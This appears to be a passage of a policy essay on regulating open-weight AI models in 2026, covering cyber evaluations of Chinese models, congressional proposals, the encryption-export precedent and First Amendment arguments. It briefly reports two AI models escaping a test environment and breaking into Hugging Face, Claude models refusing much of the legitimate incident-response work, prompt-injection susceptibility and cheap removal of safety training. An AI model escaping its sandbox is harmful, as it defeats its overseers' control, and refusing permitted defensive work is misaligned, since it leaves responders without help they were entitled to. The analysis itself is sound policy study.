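Despite the quarrel, neither side wanted a general ban. Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He opposed the reported plan to ban use by American businesses, writing that it would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

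Suppose that 10,000 American companies and 50 criminals around the world use a Chinese model. The ban would stop only the companies from using it, so it would prevent no attacks, however severe, and e would be zero in the formula for judging a restriction. Amodei acknowledged that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

His argument does not refute every case for restricting use. If a model writes insecure code, the company using it is the likely victim, so barring the company from using it could prevent that harm. A ban might also reduce Chinese developers' income and slow their next models, though this is uncertain because companies can download weights and run them without paying the developer.

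Amodei said he worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, and that this fear had little to do with open weights. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. To prevent this, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

### Do open models favour attackers or defenders?

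The letter and the reply disagree most sharply about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories appealed to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and is open to many people who inspect it for faults. The comparison has two weak points. Programmers can read source code, while even experts can interpret only parts of what a model's weights do. And a fix to open-source software protects everyone who installs it, but a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace the version they have.

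Defenders of open release have a good example. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The company made progress only after it switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2. So a closed model's safeguards can hinder people responding to an intrusion. A developer could solve much of this by giving known security teams a less restricted version without publishing it.

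Biology is a harder case for the signatories. Amodei wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences such as developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. He presented this as a worry, not a finding, and laboratory evidence so far shows that AI gives beginners only modest help. But defence is slower than attack whether or not AI has begun to make a difference.

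The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Like Thierer's resilience, this rule is well suited to scams and insecure software but poorly suited to a model that might help start a pandemic, because the harm would be demonstrated only once a pandemic had begun. Amodei preferred to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He admitted that testing would work only if it were global and included China, and thought this might be possible for biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten China too.

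### Association with a commercial motive

Anthropic's refusal to sign led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse the company of using safety to protect its business, which sells access to closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The reasoning resembles guilt by association, with a profit motive in place of a link to terrorists: Anthropic would gain if people feared open models, so its warnings about them are false.

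Anthropic would indeed gain from restrictions on open weights, and Amodei said as much about a ban. But his claim that vaccines take longer to make than viruses is no less accurate when a company that profits from closed models repeats it. A motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as when a company reports private tests that nobody else can repeat. It would also matter if the company changed its safety claims whenever its interests changed, or asked only for rules that burdened its rivals.

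Amodei's proposed tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. He also signed a letter of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, which could slow Anthropic as well. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, however, would fall mainly on Chinese competitors. Those two proposals deserve a closer look for that reason, though they could still be right.

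The same check applies to the other side. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. DoorDash, a food delivery company that signed the letter, was using Chinese open models in its own business. Google and OpenAI had more to lose because they sell closed models, so their signatures carry a little more weight, though both also publish open models.

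### What the cyber tests found

Among the feared misuses, hacking has the best evidence, because testers can let a model attack practice systems and count its successes. The British government's AI Security Institute estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

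One model is weak evidence of a trend, but CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2. CAISI gave K3 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing programs that exploit security holes.

In August Z.ai itself warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but most organisations would need longer to repair their systems. Safeguards are also of limited use in a model whose users can remove them, which congressional investigators estimated would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

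Those investigators, led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published their report on 20 November. They cited an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' chairmen concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind. But a five-month lag is within the range UK AISI had already found. The more important change is that a model that far behind the best can now do serious damage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had made a similar point in June when it urged officials to judge Chinese systems by their capabilities as well as by how far they trail.

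A five-month delay can still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using such a model would do $10 million of extra damage a month. Keeping it from them for five months prevents $50 million. If companies use the time to fix half the flaws the model could exploit, and the damage falls in proportion, they save another $5 million a month afterwards, or $60 million in the first year. If they fix nothing, the delay only postpones the harm. The benefit of withholding a model depends heavily on what defenders do in the meantime.

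Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave this risk in early 2024 therefore needs revising, and how far depends on what the model contributed. If investigators found that the banks had left open holes that ordinary scanners detect, the attacker could have managed without AI. If the model found new holes, or let one person do the work of a team, the marginal risk was large.

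Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model scored 33 percent, according to the same article.

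| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

The removal erased 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent of the test. If each score were the chance of success on a single attempt, an attacker would need only about 12 percent more attempts. The precaution would hinder attackers more if the lost points came from the hardest tasks, which unskilled attackers could least manage alone. Either way, Moonshot published a model far better at hacking than its last one. A model probably learns much of its hacking skill from ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

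### The Senate's weapon-makers

In September, attention in Congress returned to weapons of mass destruction. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. It would impose a "duty of care" on developers and let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Rozen (2026) described the negotiations in a Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. One aide gave the example of a "bad actor" who uses AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, and Cruz said he wanted to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

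Naming that user proves nothing about a particular model, and the sponsors seemed to accept this, because their draft relied on tests. The draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Rozen (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

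Such tests could turn the association with terrorists into evidence about a particular open model. They would have to show that people do better at a dangerous task with that model than with a search engine, the open models already in circulation, or the closed models a terrorist could reach. An open model found on a plotter's computer would be further evidence if the chats showed that it had got him past an obstacle. Without such evidence, pointing to terrorists shows how bad the worst outcome would be, but not whether publishing the weights makes it more likely.

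Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections. President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules, because he thought existing powers were enough.

### Association with China

The November report from the House committees is the fullest official case against Chinese open models. It opens with a comparison to Huawei and ZTE, which make telephone network equipment in China. Another House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen believed the same thing was beginning with AI. They argued that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence of its developers,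 and wrote, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing."

A manufacturer can update network equipment for years and may be able to access it remotely, whereas a downloaded model runs on the computers of the company using it and does not send data to its developer unless other software makes it do so. The comparison is strongest if the developer has trained the model to behave badly in circumstances that ordinary tests would miss, for example by writing weaker code for certain customers. The committees warned about such behaviour, and evidence of it would make Chinese origin very relevant. Investigators would need to find the behaviour in a Chinese model and show that it was deliberate, or at least more common than in American models.

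The Washington Times (2026) quotes the best-known comparison so far, a CNAS finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had reported the same ratio in 2025 from tests in which an outsider hides commands in material that an agent reads. This is a good reason for a bank to avoid those models, but an American model that did as badly would be just as unsuitable. The security gap happens to be associated with a country, and it could change with the next release.

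The Chinese developers are also accused of theft. In September a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (small chunks of text) from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. If they are right, American companies have a strong grievance, and stopping the practice might widen the gap between closed and open models. But copying does not in itself make a model more dangerous to the company that uses it.

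The committees also feared dependence on Chinese models. Chinese developers sell below cost with state support, and some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. This worry is reasonable for future models but weaker for present ones, because nobody can take back weights that a company has lawfully downloaded.

The label "Chinese" is least relevant to the South Korean attack, which the chairmen called an early warning. The attacker relied on being able to download a capable model and run it without supervision, and an equally capable American open model would have served him just as well.

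The committees' remedies were narrower than the ban that officials had reportedly considered in July. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components inside each product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This limit makes sense against hidden faults because it protects the places where one would do most harm. Brookings had complained in August that people who wanted restrictions offered little or no evidence of a threat to national security. Given CAISI's tests, that was too sweeping even then, but it was a fair criticism of claims based on nationality alone.

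A separate bill advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Buyers would learn more if the government ran the same tests on both and published all the results.

### Beijing's second thoughts

Chinese officials have also had doubts about open weights. On 8 July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as forbidding public release. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Beijing has also announced draft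 export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described as a potential shift in its long-standing support for open weights.

The House committees cited the reported limits as a sign that Beijing could withhold technology from customers who depended on it. The Wire China article describes a government that wants the prestige of open models but fears what others might do with them. Both motives may be at work. Whichever is stronger, Chinese controls could reach the developers of the most capable open models, whom no American law directly governs. Whether any government can control files that people have already copied is a separate question.

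### The position in December 2026

The United States still has no general ban on open models or on Chinese ones. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the government had not added Chinese developers to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, though Zhipu was already on it. Zhou expected Washington to rely on technical defences against copying, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

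In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills now before Congress that cover dangerous models in general. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
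| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability when a model harms outsiders in ways its developer did not intend |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need a licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of all three, but each would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other rules would take effect only after 18 months. If the lag UK AISI measured holds, open models would match the hacking skills of today's best closed models about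 a year before those rules took effect.

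## How far the encryption precedent applies to model weights

Defenders of open release often point to the 1990s, when the American government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, an effort it largely gave up in 2000. The strongest version of their argument is that encryption software was a file, so once one copy was public, anyone could make more. Foreign programmers also wrote their own versions. Criminals could therefore get strong encryption anyway, while American companies lost sales and their customers got weaker products. Model weights are files too, and foreign companies publish them, so these defenders conclude that controls on weights will fail in the same way and only people who obey the law will go without. In the formula for judging a restriction, e would be close to zero and the burden on lawful users would remain.

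In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace but much less well on software, as the 1990s showed. Open weights, he writes, "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". He also argues that restrictions can move a risk instead of reducing it, because people who lose legal access turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey is good evidence that office workers ignore their employers' rules, but it provides little evidence about how terrorists would respond to restrictions.

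Gomes draws a milder conclusion from the encryption precedent than others often do. He accepts that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially when a model has extreme capabilities, but argues that these gains may disappear if people have no supervised alternative. He wants governments to regulate the chips that run the models.

### Copying, running and making a model

Model weights most resemble encryption software in how they can be copied. Nobody can recall published weights, just as nobody could recall PGP after volunteers in Norway put it on a server.

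Copied model weights can be harder to run than copied encryption software. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, but Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A lone criminal would probably have to rent such a system from a company that could refuse him. Smaller models avoid this limit. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, runs on a single powerful graphics card.

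Making a frontier model is harder still. One programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote the first version of PGP, using mathematics that had been in print since the 1970s. California's vetoed bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. A rule about new models therefore has to cover only a small number of companies in a few countries, whereas encryption was available in hundreds of foreign products from 29 countries.

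This is the most important difference between the two cases, though there are ways around the shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained R1 despite American limits on the chips it could buy. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Altering a finished model is also cheap. In an experiment that Gomes cites, researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's service, so closed models can have this weakness too. But a company can watch for such attempts and stop offering the service.

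### Attack, defence and the worst loss

Encryption mainly defends the person who uses it. A terrorist can use it to hide his plans, but he still needs a weapon to hurt anyone. A model's weights can help with the attack itself, and they protect people only if someone builds a defence with them. Whether wide access favours attackers therefore depends on the field. In biology, defence is much slower than attack. In computer security this is less clear, because both sides can use the same model to look for flaws.

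As an invented example, suppose a country's software has 100 serious flaws. Without the model, attackers and defenders each find 20 of them, independently of each other. With the model, each side finds 90.

| | Flaws attackers can use without the model | Flaws attackers can use with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix every flaw they find | 16 | 9 |
| Defenders fix half the flaws they find | 18 | About 50 |

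The model helps defenders more than attackers in the top row, but in the bottom row it nearly triples the number of flaws that attackers can use. The result depends on how fast people test and install repairs, which a better model may not speed up much. Commey similarly says that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every repair. He also notes that volunteers who maintain software often know things about it that a central team does not, which is a reason to give many defenders access.

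The worst plausible loss differs too. Known attacks directed from abroad killed fewer than four people in the United States between 2015 and 2019, so a rule that let investigators read 5 percent of the planners' messages could have saved at most about one life every 25 years in those attacks. If a model added 100 expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example of a rare attack that kills a million people, a rule that kept 5 percent of would-be attackers from using it would save about five lives a year. The estimate for the model rests on an invented probability, unlike the encryption estimate, which comes from recorded attacks. But the comparison shows why a control that mostly fails could be worthless for encryption and still worth having for a model that helps with biological weapons.

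Encryption controls in the 1990s left lawful users with weaker security, but restrictions on open weights could cost them something different. Many could still use a closed model through its developer's service. That would be an adequate substitute for someone who drafts letters, but a poor one for a hospital that cannot send patients' records to another company or for researchers who need to examine the weights.

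### The supply of substitutes

The encryption precedent fits well on foreign availability, at least for now. Foreign open models follow the best closed ones within months. *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, an article in Just Security, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that limiting American developers alone would send users to Chinese models without slowing China. Downloads measure popularity rather than danger, but they show that users have alternatives.

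The substitutes are also cheap. Commey cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute for a long simulated attack on a computer network, which at advertised prices would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the attacker's time and the work of finding a target, and a cheaper model may not get as far.

But one government, China's, can influence most of this supply, which was not true of foreign encryption. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech put openness first among four principles and security and control second, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the remaining substitutes would soon lag further behind. Copies of older models would stay in circulation,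 but a model from 2026 might be a poor replacement for one from 2028.

### Whom does withholding delay?

The formula uses a single number, s, for everyone in the feared group. Commey's paper gives a more detailed mathematical model of what happens when a developer withholds an AI system that different people could eventually replace at different speeds.

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a closed model's answers or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders include security firms, software maintainers and hospitals. The developer can keep its AI model closed, give it to chosen defenders first and publish it later, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with almost none. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits over time and subtracts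 the harm, counting later years less. He also subtracts a one-off amount for losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights.

Each group has a rate λ at which it finds an adequate substitute, so that it takes 1/λ years on average. If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), which means 2.718 raised to the power −λt. If the model adds q to what the group can do, publishing it at once raises the group's expected ability at that date by

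q × exp(−λt)

The rates below for sophisticated attackers and defenders are Commey's illustrative starting values. He treats opportunistic attackers as having almost no other route, so their rate here is zero. The example assumes that the model is equally useful to all three groups (q = 1) and that one year has passed since the decision.

| Group | Rate λ | Has a substitute after a year if the developer withholds | Gains access only because the developer publishes |
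|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The top two rows show Commey's main result, that withholding a model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers when those attackers find substitutes faster. This does not settle whether to publish, because publication also gives opportunistic attackers something they could not otherwise have had, as the bottom row shows. The result can also change with how useful the model is to each side. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and publication then adds slightly more to the attackers' abilities than to the defenders'.

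The encryption controls fit this scheme. Ramzi Yousef resembled the sophisticated attackers, since he had encrypted his files by early 1995, when the controls limited foreign customers of American companies to 40-bit keys. The ordinary criminals Freeh worried about, who would use whatever encryption came with their computers, resembled the opportunistic group. But that group mostly gained secrecy from encryption, whereas it could gain new ways to do harm from model weights.

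Commey also examines giving defenders a head start, which works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders need five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer head start barely helps. A developer that announces an early-access programme should therefore report how quickly participants are installing repairs.

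Safeguards that users can remove still have some value in this model because they reduce casual misuse. In Commey's starting case, they prevent 62 percent of it but make defenders' work 13 percent less effective.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, the head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent. These are not probabilities, since Commey chose the input ranges himself. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32.3 percent. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2 percent where it was highest.

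So a government cannot use the model to decide what to do until someone measures its inputs, and Commey lists six that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute. The model also treats each group's speed as fixed while one developer decides, but that speed depends partly on what other developers publish. If a rule covered most developers, attackers would find substitutes more slowly, and withholding would look better than it does for a single company acting alone. The user must also supply a number for how bad a catastrophe would be. Anyone who thinks an open-weight AI system could help start a pandemic will enter a very large number, and the model will then favor withholding the weights for almost any values of the other inputs.

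### Where export controls can still act

Khawam, writing in Lawfare in September 2026, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", the places in a supply chain where a government can block everyone at once. Encryption had almost none, because a programmer needed only a computer and a textbook to write it. AI models have several, and controls at each one can stop different things.

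The June 2026 directive covered access to models that Anthropic ran itself, so it could not have affected a downloaded model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive's legal basis as novel because the department claimed jurisdiction over an AI model and treated giving someone access as an export.

A government could also act before the weights are published. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, could have slowed the spread of a secret model but left developers free to make one public. Requiring tests before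 publication would fill that gap without banning open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says this does not mean open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk. The failure of the encryption controls is weak evidence against such tests, because the tests would apply while the developer still had the only copy.

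Chip controls reach further than other controls because foreign developers need chips too. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market are already weakening the chip controls. It recommends several layers of control, assuming that people will get around any single one. Gomes proposes building controls into the chips, which would keep a signed record of every large training run. He concedes that older chips would keep working without such records for years, and that governments could use the same mechanism to spy on legitimate research or shut down people they dislike.

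Checking who downloads weights is the least promising form of control. Export licences for open models would force developers to verify every user's identity, which another article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The article adds that such controls do little about domestic misuse. They would also fail as soon as one approved user posted a copy, which is how LLaMA leaked in 2023.

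### Are model weights speech?

Companies and civil liberties groups also draw a legal argument from the 1990s. In the Bernstein case, judges treated encryption source code as speech under the First Amendment, although the ruling never became binding. During the Commerce Department's 2024 study of open weights, a group of digital rights organisations and academics warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the same right. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the department also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

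Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the encryption precedent does not extend to weights. On his reading, the Bernstein judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and they expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. He argues that weights are closer to object code because they are billions of numbers that tell a machine what to do, and even an expert cannot read them. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he adds that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech.

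Two later encryption-era cases show that even source code had limited protection. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech. The next year another court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was also protected, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the program did. In 2026 judges upheld New Jersey's ban on printable gun files on similar grounds, ruling that purely functional code is not protected.

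Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He doubts this would happen often, since most people use AI through a company's service. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if its reason was important and unrelated to suppressing the message.

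The fullest reply to Rozenshtein is *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) by Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia. Paradis argues that Rozenshtein treats weights as instructions when they are data, and that in a language model this data represents an enormous collection of human speech that people selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read the weights, because nobody can read the grooves of a CD either.

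His argument is strongest on the choice of training data, which involves human judgement. The CD comparison is weaker, because a CD plays back a recorded song, whereas a model can produce endless answers, including contradictory ones. Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, make this point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. ChatGPT may say that Paul is the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. The three professors do not claim that every law on weights would be constitutional.

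Other writers disagree about how much of an AI model the Constitution protects. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers' choices of training data and safeguards are protected, and that Americans have a right to receive what a model produces. His case is stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the Constitution may protect algorithms and outputs but probably not weights.

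The answer would change what the government has to prove. If Paradis is right, a law limiting publication would face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. Officials would need evidence that a particular kind of model adds to the danger, and pointing to terrorists would not be enough. Some laws survive strict scrutiny, as Paradis acknowledges, and preventing a pandemic is about as compelling a reason as there could be. If Rozenshtein is right, judges would demand much less evidence, and any demand for more would have to come from Congress.

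Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to settle the question. When the government licenses speech, American courts generally expect a quick decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. The State Department took nearly two years to decide whether Cody Wilson's gun files needed a licence. An open model delayed that long would probably be obsolete by the time it was released.
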